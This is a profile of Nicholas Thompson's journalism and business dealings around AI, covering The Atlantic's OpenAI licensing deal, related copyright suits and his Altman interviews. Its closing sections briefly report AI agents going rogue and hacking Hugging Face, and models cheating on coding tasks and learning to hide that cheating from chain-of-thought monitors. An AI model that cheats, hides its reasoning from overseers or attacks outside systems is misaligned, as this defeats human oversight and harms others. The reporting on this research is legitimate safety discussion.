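# Nicholas Thompson on artificial intelligence

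## From editing WIRED to running The Atlantic

Nicholas Thompson is an American journalist and media executive. He has been chief executive of The Atlantic, a magazine of politics, culture and ideas founded in 1857, since February 2021. He edited The New Yorker's website from 2012 to 2017 and was editor-in-chief of WIRED, a magazine about technology, from 2017 to 2020. Much of his work has involved artificial intelligence. He has interviewed people who build it and politicians who want to govern it, and he co-founded a small company that used it. He signed the 2024 agreement that lets OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, use The Atlantic's articles, and he comments on AI in short videos and a podcast.

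Thompson is also on the board of ProRata.AI, according to his website. The company's search service estimates how much of each answer came from each publisher and shares revenue accordingly. On Masters of Scale, a business podcast, he called this "a really good model" for paying the press. He may be right, but his board seat gives him a reason to favor the company.

In training, an AI model learns from large amounts of text, which may include a publisher's archive. AI search writes an answer to a question, sometimes with links, instead of listing pages as a search engine does. An AI agent carries out tasks in several steps, such as browsing websites, with little human direction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. Publishers worry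 most about training, which uses their work, and AI search, which may give readers answers without their needing to visit the publishers' sites.

### Artificial intelligence at WIRED

Thompson joined WIRED as a senior editor in 2005 and returned in 2017 to run it. An episode description for the podcast Decoder on Chartable credits him with turning to AI there "well before anyone else". That is generous, since The New York Times was reporting on deep learning in 2012. But he kept writing and interviewing while he ran the magazine, and AI was one of the subjects he covered himself.

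In an early piece, from August 2017, Thompson wrote about Instagram's attempt to filter hostile comments with machine learning. The headline, which included a disguised expletive, posed the question of whether cleaning up the internet was a good idea. He remained interested in what software should do about bad conversation, and later helped found a company focused on that question.

WIRED published his best-known AI interview of the period, with French president Emmanuel Macron, on March 31, 2018. Macron had just presented a national AI strategy at the Collège de France in Paris. Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence* puts the government's spending at €1.5 billion over five years, with another €500 million in private money. Macron described a "winner takes all" race with the United States and China and said AI could put democracy in jeopardy, according to Axios' *Macron on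 how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018).

Macron's answer to that danger was openness about algorithms. He committed the French state to opening up the algorithms it used, and companies that took public money would have to do the same. He wanted to be able to assure citizens that such systems carried no bias, "at least no unfair bias", as EPIC's *French President* (2018) quotes him. (EPIC is an American privacy group that campaigns for this kind of transparency, so it was sympathetic to his position.) For other companies he offered only a prediction. He told Thompson that start-ups would begin to explain their algorithms to win customers, and that this would push larger companies to follow, as BloombergQuint's *Tech Must Open Up About Algorithms as AI Takes Hold, Macron Says* (2018) reported. His strategy also depended on persuading Europeans to share more of their data,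 which gives the talk of transparency a practical motive, since people hand over data more readily to systems they trust.

These were Macron's concerns, and he was promoting a program he had launched days earlier. Thompson chose the subject, asked the questions and later explained the answers on public radio. In The World's *Artificial intelligence, the French way*, he compared the French plan with the American and Chinese ones and said why Macron thought Europe was well placed.

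In October 2018 Thompson moderated a conversation about "hacking" human beings between the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against manipulative design in apps. To hack a person is to know their habits and weaknesses well enough to steer what they do, ideally without their noticing. Toda's *How Humans Get Hacked* (2018), a notice of the event, repeats a comparison between using the internet and playing chess against a supercomputer worth billions of dollars that will win every time. The comparison exaggerates, since a system that is good at picking the next video can't necessarily control anyone's will, and people do close the app. But the imbalance of information is real, because the company can run experiments on millions of users, while each user has only their own experience to go on.

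Here too the theory came from Thompson's guests, but his own reporting had led him to a related worry. In February 2018 he co-wrote WIRED's cover story on two years of crisis at Facebook, an 11,000-word investigation based on interviews with more than fifty people, most of them current or former employees.

Thompson's last big WIRED interview, in May 2019, was a technical one with Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google. Hinton had just shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks, which are programs, loosely modeled on the brain, that learn from examples. They mainly discussed how the networks work and why so few researchers had believed in them for so long. Hinton did not become famous for warning that AI might escape human control until 2023, when he left Google, and it would be a mistake to read that alarm into the 2019 interview.

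### The essay on an AI cold war

The best source for Thompson's own opinions in these years is *The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All*, an essay dated October 23, 2018. He wrote it with Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. It is impossible to say which man contributed what, but both signed the essay.

It starts from the view that digital technology was entering a new stage centered on AI, and that the two leading countries were "retreating into positions of competitive isolation, like players across a Go board", in a passage reprinted by the newsletter NextDraft in *AI, AI, Oh…*. Go was a pointed choice because the game is revered in China, and a program from Google's DeepMind had beaten the world's best players in 2016 and 2017. In the summer of 2017, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

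Americans who worried about China mostly worried about losing their technological lead. Thompson and Bremmer agreed that the lead was at stake but thought something larger was too. Liberal democracies were already anxious about their own health, and in China AI looked like "an incredibly powerful enabler of authoritarian rule". Watching a population used to take an army of informers, but a state that can match faces, payments and messages automatically needs far fewer of them. If the same tools help a government anticipate discontent, dictatorship begins to lose one of its old weaknesses, not knowing what its people think. Thompson and Bremmer asked whether the digital revolution tends toward tyranny and whether anyone can stop it.

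The essay's title describes the cold war as a threat to "us all", Americans and Chinese alike, so an American victory would not remove the danger. If isolation causes the harm, the remedy is for the two countries to stay in contact over AI and stop treating every advance by one as a loss for the other.

The essay's two fears are in tension. If AI does strengthen authoritarian rule, selling China advanced chips and sharing research with it helps build what Thompson and Bremmer feared. A hawk could accept their whole account of Chinese surveillance and conclude that the United States should cut China off faster. Thompson and Bremmer could reply that isolation would not stop Beijing from developing the tools, and that Washington would only lose its influence over how other countries use them. Which side is right depends largely on how far China can get without American technology, which nobody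 knew in 2018.

Policy has since moved in the direction the hawks wanted. The law firm Morrison Foerster described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) an American rule that requires licenses for advanced chips even in data centers outside China, if those centers supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A month earlier, Beijing had proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The phrase "AI cold war" has also remained in use, and The Wall Street Journal (2025) put it in a headline seven years after WIRED did.

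The forecast of isolation has held up, though ideas still cross the border more easily than chips do, and the Chinese draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The forecast about tyranny is much harder to judge, and export controls are not evidence for or against it. The essay's picture of two players at a board also leaves out companies. GZERO Media, the publishing arm of Bremmer's firm, later described AI supremacy as a goal of every government and company with the resources to compete. It also doubted that today's powers would cooperate to halt an arms race, as they might have done at the end of the Cold War.

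### What the chief executive controls

Two years after the essay, Thompson left journalism for management. On Masters of Scale, he explained the move using comparative advantage, the economic idea that what counts is what you do best relative to your peers. He said plenty of people at The New Yorker wrote better than he did, but fewer could work out how to pay for serious journalism. His record gave this some support. Readership of The New Yorker's site rose almost sevenfold in his time there, and WIRED's digital subscriptions grew by roughly 300 percent, according to MediaPost's *'The Atlantic' Taps 'Wired' EIC Nicholas Thompson As CEO*.

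By Thompson's account, The Atlantic was losing $20 million to $30 million a year and had laid off a fifth of its staff. Its recovery came mostly from subscriptions, after hundreds of small experiments with the paywall, and by September 2026 it was profitable and had 1.6 million subscribers, according to Channels with Peter Kafka's *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*.

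The magazine's majority owner is Emerson Collective, the organization through which Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Apple co-founder Steve Jobs, invests and does philanthropy. Morris (2017) reported in *Laurene Powell Jobs Buys a Majority Stake in ‘The Atlantic’* that Emerson Collective had agreed to buy its stake in July 2017. The seller, David Bradley, kept a minority share, and Poynter (2017) noted that Powell Jobs had an option to buy him out over the next few years. Bradley was still a minority owner when The Atlantic hired Thompson in December 2020. Powell Jobs became chair of the board the following month.

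Thompson runs the business side of The Atlantic. The company's announcement put him in charge of its strategy and the teams for corporate services, advertising, and "product, engineering, and growth", but did not include journalism, according to Axios' *Wired's Nicholas Thompson named CEO of The Atlantic* (2020) (Powell Jobs is also an investor in Axios). Thompson and Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor-in-chief, both report directly to the board.

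The arrangement follows a rule at many publications that commercial executives have no say over what journalists publish. An editor who answered to the person selling advertisements would have a reason to soften coverage of advertisers. AI makes the problem worse, because if Goldberg worked for Thompson, the editor whose reporters cover OpenAI would answer to the man who signed a contract with the company.

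Thompson says he keeps to the rule. "I have no idea what we're gonna publish today," he told the interviewer in Long Lead's *Running on AI*, and added that the magazine could run a critical review of his own book. The Atlantic's journalists have also attacked the OpenAI agreement in the magazine's own pages, which is better evidence than his word alone.

Still, the separation has limits. Thompson decides how strict the paywall is, which affects how many people read the journalists' work, and the company spends its profits largely on hiring more journalists. He can also license what they write. The separation is less clear now that he interviews people again, on his podcast. Tani (2026), in *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic*, reported that the podcast had caused friction at the magazine. Owens (2026), in *The Atlantic's CEO enters his influencer era*, thought it harmless, partly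 because Thompson makes it outside the newsroom and says so at the start of each episode.

### Speakeasy AI

In 2022, a year into the job, Thompson returned to the problem of bad conversation online, this time as a founder. In *Nicholas Thompson on Amplica Labs Acquisition of Speakeasy AI*, he traces the project to talks with Bremmer and with Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Emerson Collective, about tools that might help democracy work better. He and Krikorian built a social media platform, first called Narwhal and later Speakeasy AI. Emerson Collective backed it, so the owner of The Atlantic was supporting a side venture by her own chief executive and her head of technology. According to Axios (2024), some people saw the platform as a possible alternative to Twitter, which was in turmoil under Elon Musk.

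The platform ranked comments by how thoughtful and informative other people judged them to be. Most social networks reward whatever provokes a reaction, and the founders hoped this ranking would make trolling pointless and keep users out of ideological echo chambers. Flynn reported in *Axios Pro Covers Amplica Labs' Acquisition of Speakeasy AI* that they recruited people who disagreed with one another and hosted about 500 conversations in a test version.

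How much of this was AI is less clear than the name suggests. Thompson mentions using AI to bring new voices into discussions that were going well. The buyer's press release, McCourt Global's *Amplica Labs Acquires AI Platform Speakeasy to Improve Civil Dialogue Online*, refers to "AI-driven curation and moderation", but a company announcing a purchase in 2024 had good reason to emphasize AI. Flynn describes the ranking as based on feedback from people.

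Thompson says that the conversations were good and that users loved them, but those are a founder's impressions of a small group of volunteers. It is hard to know whether the method would have worked with a larger and angrier crowd, because it was never tried with one. The founders saw no route to rapid growth and no business model for a public platform, so they tried to make Speakeasy a supplier of software to other companies.

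The buyer, Amplica Labs, was a 32-person firm in Los Angeles and part of Project Liberty, a $500 million effort by the businessman Frank McCourt to give people more control over their data and online lives. Amplica bought the technology but did not take on the team, all of whom had other jobs in the media industry. Neither side disclosed the price. Amplica announced the purchase on April 19, 2024, and Thompson's agreement with OpenAI followed in May.

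## The 2024 deal with OpenAI

On May 29, 2024, The Atlantic and OpenAI announced a content licensing deal, a contract that lets an AI company use a publisher's articles in return for money, technology or visibility. Vox Media, which owns The Verge and New York Magazine, announced one with OpenAI the same day, and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, had signed a week earlier. The New York Times had instead sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Thompson has argued that The Atlantic's deal helps the Times with its lawsuit.

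### What the companies agreed

OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024) lists the public terms. ChatGPT could use The Atlantic's articles in its answers, with the magazine's name and a link to the full article. The Atlantic's product team would get "privileged access" to OpenAI's technology and advise the company on how news should appear in its products. The team would also test OpenAI's tools on an experimental website called Atlantic Labs.

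The announcement did not mention training. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* reported the same day that OpenAI could also train its models on the archive. Thompson gave more detail in July, in a conversation with Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, on the podcast Decoder. According to the transcript, The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI*, OpenAI could train on Atlantic stories for two years and would then destroy the data. The Atlantic received credits for OpenAI's models, which its engineers were using to build tools. It agreed to appear in a search product that OpenAI had promised but not yet launched, and it got a direct line to OpenAI for complaints about issues such as how ChatGPT linked to news sites.

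In its press release, The Atlantic (2024) added that Labs would not involve the editorial team and that the magazine did not use AI to create its journalism. The copy on OpenAI's site lacks this passage. The Atlantic's head of communications, Anna Bross, said the contract was "not a syndication license". OpenAI could not reproduce whole articles or long excerpts, and it could display no more than is allowed under fair use, the part of American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. This is an awkward limit for a contract because publishers and AI companies are in court over how much copying fair use permits.

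The price has not been made public. Thompson told The Verge that a nondisclosure agreement covered it, that the money was material to The Atlantic's revenue in 2024 and 2025, and that nobody should extrapolate to 2026. He had tried to estimate roughly how much journalism had contributed to OpenAI's value and what share The Atlantic deserved, but admitted that the answer depended heavily on how he weighted each factor. OpenAI did not guarantee any traffic, and the companies did not publish what the credits were worth or which of ChatGPT's outputs The Atlantic could control.

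The secrecy angered the staff. In the NewsGuild of New York's *The Atlantic Union alarmed, demands answers after licensing, product deal with OpenAI* (2024), dated the day after the announcement, unionized editorial and business employees complained that they had learned of the agreement mostly from outside sources, and that management had referred them to the same outside reporting when they asked about the terms. They wanted the terms and a meeting. Thompson did hold an all-hands meeting, which he later described as "quite aggressive". He calls the deal a fair exchange of value, but nobody outside the two companies can check that without knowing the price.

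### The bet on AI search

Thompson said in the announcement that searching with AI models would become "one of the fundamental ways that people navigate the web". If so, he reasoned, The Atlantic would do better to appear in the models' answers.

Damon Beres doubted this in *A Devil’s Bargain With OpenAI*, which The Atlantic itself published on the day of the deal. He noted that Google's new AI answers had advised people to eat rocks and put glue in pizza sauce. A chatbot might also attribute an invented idea to a real journalist, and he wondered whether readers would make the effort to check. Because language models guess at likely words and do not look up facts, he wrote, this path "may well be a dead end" for publishers.

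Thompson agreed in July that AI search worked badly, but he expected engineers to fix it. Until they did, he thought, readers would keep using Google and The Atlantic would keep the visitors it got from there. He told The Verge that in three years AI search would "absolutely not" send the magazine as many readers as Google did in 2024, though he hoped it would send some.

Chatbots have since become a common way to look things up, so that part of the forecast was right, but they have not sent publishers a proportionate number of visitors. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* gives figures from the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. In 2015 Google copied two pages for every visitor it sent to a site. By June 2025 Google copied 18 pages per visitor and OpenAI copied 1,500. The comparison is somewhat unfair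 to OpenAI, because some of its crawlers collect text for training and are not meant to send visitors to sites. Still, the figures would discourage a publisher that signed mainly to gain readers.

Thompson also wanted influence over how AI search was designed. He told Patel that Facebook's News Feed had begun with perhaps twenty basic mistakes, which publishers had not corrected in time. One was that an invented publication from Macedonia could look exactly like an established one. He thought AI search was still new enough to get right, including how much text to show, how to link and how far to summarize. He feared it would produce a 900-word summary of a 901-word article.

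Beres compared the deal to Facebook's earlier partnerships with publishers. In 2016, Facebook paid BuzzFeed to use Facebook Live, its video service, but later lost interest in such partnerships. BuzzFeed was worth $1.7 billion in 2016 and about 6 percent of that by the time of the OpenAI deal. Thompson replied that the publishers who suffered had bet their businesses on Facebook and changed their stories to suit it, whereas The Atlantic would publish what it would have published anyway. This is a good response to the fear that OpenAI will influence the magazine's journalism, but it doesn't show that the magazine can influence OpenAI.

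Another Atlantic writer, Matteo Wong, wrote in June 2024 that a good chatbot and a good index of the web "could be fundamentally at odds", in an article quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2024). A chatbot is useful because it blends many sources into one fluent answer, but careful attribution requires it to keep them separate. A partner with a direct line to OpenAI can get a broken link repaired, as Thompson says has happened, but asking OpenAI to make its product less fluent for the sake of its sources is a much bigger request.

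### Who gains more

Patel told Thompson that the complaint he had heard most often was that OpenAI would pay for two years and benefit forever. Thompson cited the deletion clause in response. He said OpenAI trained each new model on new data, so it would need another contract by GPT-6, and The Atlantic would still have something to sell.

The clause helps, but less than Thompson suggested. A model trained during the two years keeps what it learned, and AI companies often use one model's output to train the next. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and outsiders cannot check what it was trained on.

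Journalists at The Atlantic and Vox Media objected to dealing with a company that had taken their work without asking and might put some of them out of a job. Thompson had some sympathy. He had discovered that Meta had trained its Llama models on his 2009 book about the Cold War, and he told The Verge it felt like a "violation". But he thought a chief executive had to put the feeling aside. He compared AI to a hurricane, saying that it is tempting to be angry at it but a farmer does better to work out which new crops to plant. Patel replied that treating technology companies as weather makes their choices look inevitable. Thompson conceded that the hurricane might be the wrong example, since publishers did have some control at the start.

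He was blunter about the AI companies in January 2026. In Masters of Scale's *How to save a magazine*, he said that they had scraped The Atlantic's work "clearly in violation of our terms of service" and probably of copyright law, and then built products that competed with it. "None of these partners can be trusted," he said, though some of the people running the companies were his friends. He argued that the companies would always prefer to make the money themselves, so publishers should rely on the companies' economic incentives, not their goodwill. This view of partnership is less trusting than the one in the press release, but he remained "100% confident" that signing was right.

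### A market price, and the Times suit

Thompson told Patel that by "setting a market" the deal would make it easier for other publishers to sell, and more likely that the Times, which refused to sign a deal, would win its lawsuit. Willison (2024), in *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI*, picked out the same passage and explained that such deals establish a market value for training content, which matters to fair use.

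American judges weigh four factors in deciding whether copying is fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's potential market. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", is more likely to be favored under the first factor. Thompson's deal bears on the fourth. If AI companies routinely pay to train on journalism, a company that trains without paying deprives the publisher of a fee it could have earned, whereas that loss is hypothetical if nobody pays. Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* notes that a group of authors lost to Meta before an otherwise skeptical judge because they had failed to show evidence of harm.

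The federal appeals court in New York, where the Times sued, set a precedent for this in 1994. It ruled against Texaco, which had photocopied scientific articles for its researchers. The court counted the publishers' lost fees as harm, partly because the publishers already had a workable way to sell licenses.

But the argument can be circular. An owner can ask a fee for any use, so if every unpaid fee counted as harm, no copying would ever be fair. Courts are therefore reluctant to count lost license fees as harm once they find a use transformative. In 2025, two federal judges in California found AI training transformative, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, and neither treated lost training fees as harm. Thompson's contract is therefore useful evidence mainly before a judge who already doubts that training is transformative.

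The contract covers training, current articles and technical cooperation for one undisclosed sum, so it is also unclear what OpenAI was mainly paying for. Charlie Warzel, also of The Atlantic, spoke to executives who had negotiated with OpenAI. He concluded, in comments Nieman Lab quoted in June 2024, that the company cared far more about live access for its search tools than about training data. If he was right, the deal shows that there is a market for live access but gives a court much weaker evidence of a market for training data.

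The American government, which supports OpenAI in the Times case, has drawn the same distinction. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) says that publishers can sell, and have sold, access to real-time and paywalled material whether or not training is fair use. It adds that a duty to pay for training would leave the field to the largest technology companies and subsidize "old mainstream media companies".

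Because the price was secret, the deal gave other publishers little guidance. They could learn only that OpenAI was willing to pay something, although a court can demand to see the contract. Thompson said antitrust law stopped him from bargaining jointly with Jim Bankoff, the head of Vox Media. Separate deals were the closest he could come to coordination. A consortium would probably divide the money by word count, which would not suit publications that think their words are worth more.

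The court has combined the Times case with suits by other publishers, among them the Chicago Tribune, The Intercept and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, its partner Microsoft and the publishers all asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The publishers claim rights to more than 10.8 million works. OpenAI says its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that repeated an article word for word, according to PPC Land. OpenAI also says the publishers' traffic has not suffered.

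Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that OpenAI relies on the California rulings, while the Times answers that they do not bind a New York court and that the authors in those cases never showed that AI output competed with their books. Axios and Vox Media both have contracts with OpenAI, so much of the reporting on these deals comes from companies that signed one. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the publishers were still waiting for a decision on November 2. A trial could follow in 2027.

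The parties may settle first. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, explained why he thinks OpenAI might settle. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its suit against OpenAI with a commercial deal, according to Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026).

Thompson saw in 2024 that every news organization would get much more money from AI companies if the Times won its lawsuit, and much less if it lost. The Atlantic keeps what OpenAI paid in either case, so the deal was a hedge as well as a favor to the Times. The Times' publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, is more combative. In a speech covered by the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news*, he said his profession has been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" about abuses by AI companies.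 Yet the Times has also licensed its work to one AI company while suing three others.

### Regrets, and a suit of his own

The contract's two-year term ended around May 2026. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether they renewed it. That September, Thompson discussed on Channels with Peter Kafka what the deal had and had not delivered.

Thompson reportedly regrets not signing more deals. "In retrospect, I would have done deals with every AI company," he said, according to avisainewsletter, in *The Atlantic’s “Deal with the Devil” Carries a Warning for Every Leader*. His reason was that the price of training data had collapsed. He also wished he had introduced the OpenAI deal to the staff differently, and thought anger about AI had made the company miss other opportunities. The newsletter does not say where he made these remarks, but *The 'Plummeting' Value of Training Data* (Pachal,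 2024) reports that he had already cited the price collapse at a Reuters conference in December 2024. Kelly's list of deals is consistent with this, since training is becoming less common in them.

The regret makes sense only if other companies would have paid. In 2024 Thompson told Patel that The Atlantic had talked to all the large AI companies and reached a deal with one. Staff anger may have limited his choices, but a shortage of acceptable offers may have too. If prices were bound to fall, perhaps because AI companies could generate their own training text, selling early was wise for The Atlantic but did little to create a lasting market for everyone else.

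Thompson had never ruled out going to court. In February 2025 The Atlantic joined more than a dozen publishers, including Condé Nast, Forbes, The Guardian and Vox Media, in suing Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The publishers accused Cohere of training on their articles without permission, reproducing or closely summarizing them for users, and attributing invented articles to real publications. In November 2025 a judge in New York refused to dismiss the claim that such summaries can infringe copyright even when they don't copy word for word. Thompson presumably meant this lawsuit when he told Masters of Scale that The Atlantic was party to one. Vox Media had also signed with OpenAI, so for both companies the contract with one AI firm and the suit against another were parts of the same negotiation with the AI industry.

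### Google, crawlers and agents

Google matters more to The Atlantic's traffic than OpenAI does, but Google has paid nothing for AI search. Thompson told The Verge that publishers have less leverage over Google because, while they can turn OpenAI away, "you can't block Google" without losing the readers it sends.

After ChatGPT appeared, The Atlantic studied how many of those readers it might lose anyway. The staff took the hundred most common Google searches that led people to the site, and a random sample of rarer ones, and considered whether people would still make each search if everyone had a perfect chatbot. They would no longer search for "What is the meaning of life", which used to lead to an article by Arthur Brooks, but they would still search for The Atlantic by name, and the people who do that are the most likely to subscribe. The staff predicted that traffic would fall much more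 steeply than subscriptions.

Thompson concluded that the magazine could survive with very little Google traffic, though it would lose advertising and its writers would lose readers. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that he had told the whole company to assume the traffic would fall toward zero. That was prudent, and a business with over a million subscribers can plan for such a loss more comfortably than a publisher that depends on advertising. PPC Land cites a randomized study in which Google's AI summaries cut clicks to publishers by 39.8 percent.

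The Atlantic has tried to keep out other AI companies' crawlers, the programs that visit websites and copy their pages. It first used a robots.txt file, a notice asking crawlers to stay away, which Thompson compared to a no-trespassing sign that AI companies ignored. It then turned to Cloudflare, which can block them. Thompson told Masters of Scale that he wished the industry had started sooner. One reason to block early appears in the Times suit, where OpenAI argues that publishers who took months to block its browsing tool had implicitly licensed the copies it made in the meantime.

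Blocking gives a publisher something to bargain with, but Thompson does not want another lump sum. He said one-time fees are not the "real exchange of value" that the web needs. He suggested that Google's Gemini could identify which users are likely to subscribe to The Atlantic and show them a link, or that subscribers could log in through ChatGPT and get answers that draw on the magazine. As of January 2026, no large AI company had done either. He hoped one might want a reputation as the ethical choice. If none did, he looked to lawsuits and to legislation in Europe or Australia.

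By September he was telling Kafka that publishers may need to make money from a web increasingly run by bots and AI agents. An agent that reads an article for someone is useless to advertisers and won't become a loyal reader, so the obvious course is to charge for the visit. In 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that lets websites set a price for each page a crawler requests. The system can work only if sites can tell software from people, which is becoming harder now that some agents use ordinary browsers. Subscribers who send an agent to fetch an article may also reasonably feel that they have already paid for it.

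## The daily videos, the podcast and the interviews with Sam Altman

Thompson explains AI to the public in a series of short videos called "The most interesting thing in tech". Each video covers a single story, and he posts one on LinkedIn almost every day. Thompson says he has roughly two million followers across all platforms. That is more people than subscribe to The Atlantic, though following him is free. The videos are sponsored, according to Channels with Peter Kafka, and he makes them in his own name.

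In one TikTok video, Thompson gave six takeaways from a lunch with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. techyes' *Ceo nick thompson has six takeaways from a lunch* lists three of them: AI's capabilities far exceed the change it has brought so far, OpenAI is competing with Apple on hardware, and memory is OpenAI's biggest "moat", or lasting advantage over rivals. Memory here means what ChatGPT retains about each user, so someone who has told it about their job, health and family for two years would have to start again with another chatbot.

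Chatbot memory matters to publishers too. Thompson has suggested that chatbots could spot likely subscribers and send them to The Atlantic, and a chatbot that remembers its users could do this well. But it would then have more information about the magazine's readers than the magazine does. The format has a weakness here, because a list of takeaways from a private lunch doesn't separate what Altman claimed from what Thompson concluded, and no third person is there to disagree.

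Thompson keeps returning to the gap between what AI can do and what it has changed. He opened his 2024 interview with Altman on the subject. In 2026 he asked Altman why AI had not yet made an impact in business, and a month later he asked the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson why powerful AI wasn't showing up in GDP.

### A podcast with a sponsor

The podcast, *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, began on December 4, 2024, with an episode on machine consciousness featuring Geoffrey Hinton, whom Thompson had interviewed for WIRED five years earlier. Play Podcasts lists 27 full episodes up to June 10, 2026. The early episodes run for less than half an hour, and most of the 2026 ones run for about fifty minutes. Thompson has booked critics of the industry, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the privacy philosopher Carissa Véliz, and optimists such as Kevin Kelly, a co-founder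 of WIRED.

Atlantic Re:think, the magazine's studio for sponsored content, produces *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*. The studio is separate from the newsroom. The podcast's sponsor is PwC, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI. The podcast credits PwC as a collaborator on the trailer for the 2026 season and on two of its episodes, and the web address of a first-season episode includes "pwc-2024".

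PwC has also supplied guests, and its executives appeared in four of the first 19 episodes. Dan Priest, its chief AI officer, appeared twice, and two of his colleagues shared an episode about AI and the environment. In the October 29, 2025 episode, Thompson and Matt Wood, PwC's global and U.S. commercial technology and innovation officer, discussed how companies can survive disruption and manage teams of people and AI agents, which is close to what PwC sells. No PwC executive is listed as a guest in the 2026 season up to June 10, so the sponsor's presence on air seems to have shrunk as the guests became more famous.

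On May 29, 2024, the day of The Atlantic's own deal with OpenAI, PwC announced that it would become OpenAI's largest corporate customer for ChatGPT and the first company to resell it. So when Altman came on the podcast, both the host's company and the season's sponsor had done business with OpenAI. The written description of his episode mentions neither relationship.

A clearer conflict of interest arose in November 2025, when Thompson interviewed Bill Gross, the founder of ProRata. The episode's description calls the company "a bold attempt" at fairness to creators but does not mention Thompson's seat on its board. Thompson's interests were the same as Gross's, whereas he at least has reasons to be tough on OpenAI, since The Atlantic wants more from that company than it has been offered.

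### Altman in Geneva, May 2024

Thompson interviewed Altman at the AI for Good summit in Geneva on May 30, 2024, one day after their companies announced their deal. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, organized the summit. Thompson was on stage and Altman appeared by video, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024).

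At the time, OpenAI faced what SHOOTonline described as "a rising tide of concern" about its business practices and its handling of safety. The actress Scarlett Johansson had complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded eerily like hers, after she had turned down Altman's request to use her own. Although OpenAI was a new partner, Thompson asked Altman about the complaint and about criticisms from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who had voted to fire Altman in 2023. Altman replied that the voice was not Johansson's and was not meant to be, and said he disagreed with Toner's account.

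Thompson opened by asking Altman which good and bad changes people would notice first once AI began to matter, according to the Chinese transcript published by Tencent's 腾讯科技, *奥特曼谈AI的机遇与人类自我反思,顺便夸了中国* (2024). Altman named productivity, especially among programmers, as the first benefit and cybersecurity as the first danger. He also expected 10 to 20 large language models to survive worldwide, with China developing its own. According to Digital Watch's *Sam Altman* (2024), he argued that regulation should develop along with society's use of the technology.

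Thompson and Altman discussed interpretability, the effort to work out how a model reaches its decisions. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman said, as quoted in Inquirer's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works*. Thompson then asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing new and more powerful models. Altman answered that people don't understand the brain neuron by neuron either, yet they know a person can follow rules and explain a decision.

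It was a good follow-up, but the answer overlooks an important difference between people and AI models. People trust one another's explanations because they have long experience of other people and can punish liars. They have much less experience of AI models, and each new model may behave differently from the last. The comparison shows that trust doesn't require complete understanding, but not how much understanding is enough for a system more capable than the people checking it.

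### Altman again, April 2026

The second interview came out on April 29, 2026, and lasted 53 minutes. Thompson recorded it at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. The contract between his company and OpenAI had about a month left.

He began where the Geneva exchange had left off, by asking, "Is our understanding of AI keeping pace with its growth in power?" This question is harder to deflect than the 2024 version, because OpenAI can learn more about its models every year and still fall behind if the models improve faster than the methods for studying them.

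In Geneva, Altman had resisted the idea that poor understanding was a reason to hold back new models. Soon afterwards, a swarm of OpenAI agents went rogue during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "We are just sailing in unknown waters," Altman said in September, in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He suspected that progress on alignment and safety would set OpenAI's pace from then on, and he now expected companies to slow their releases until their controls caught up. This is a forecast, though, and it leaves Altman free to decide when the controls are good enough.

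Thompson then spent almost six minutes, more than on any other subject, discussing whether chain of thought is the key to trusting a model. A chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If it is a faithful record, a person or another program can read it and catch a model that is planning to cheat.

By then there was evidence on both sides. Researchers at OpenAI had reported in 2025 that reading a model's reasoning exposed cheating on programming tasks much better than watching its actions alone. But when they trained the model to avoid suspicious thoughts, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Anthropic tested honesty more directly in the same year by slipping hints into questions. When its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint to reach an answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Written reasoning that describes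 misbehavior is therefore strong evidence of it, but the lack of such a description proves little. A company that relies on the method also has to avoid training its models to produce reassuring thoughts.

After a discussion of open-source AI, cybersecurity and "infected" agents, Thompson asked whether AI had reached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. The answer depends largely on the definition. Models already wrote much of the code used to develop their successors, but people still chose the goals and decided what to release. Altman had a stake in the answer because he had announced in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Two weeks later Thompson asked the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had no product to promote, the same question.

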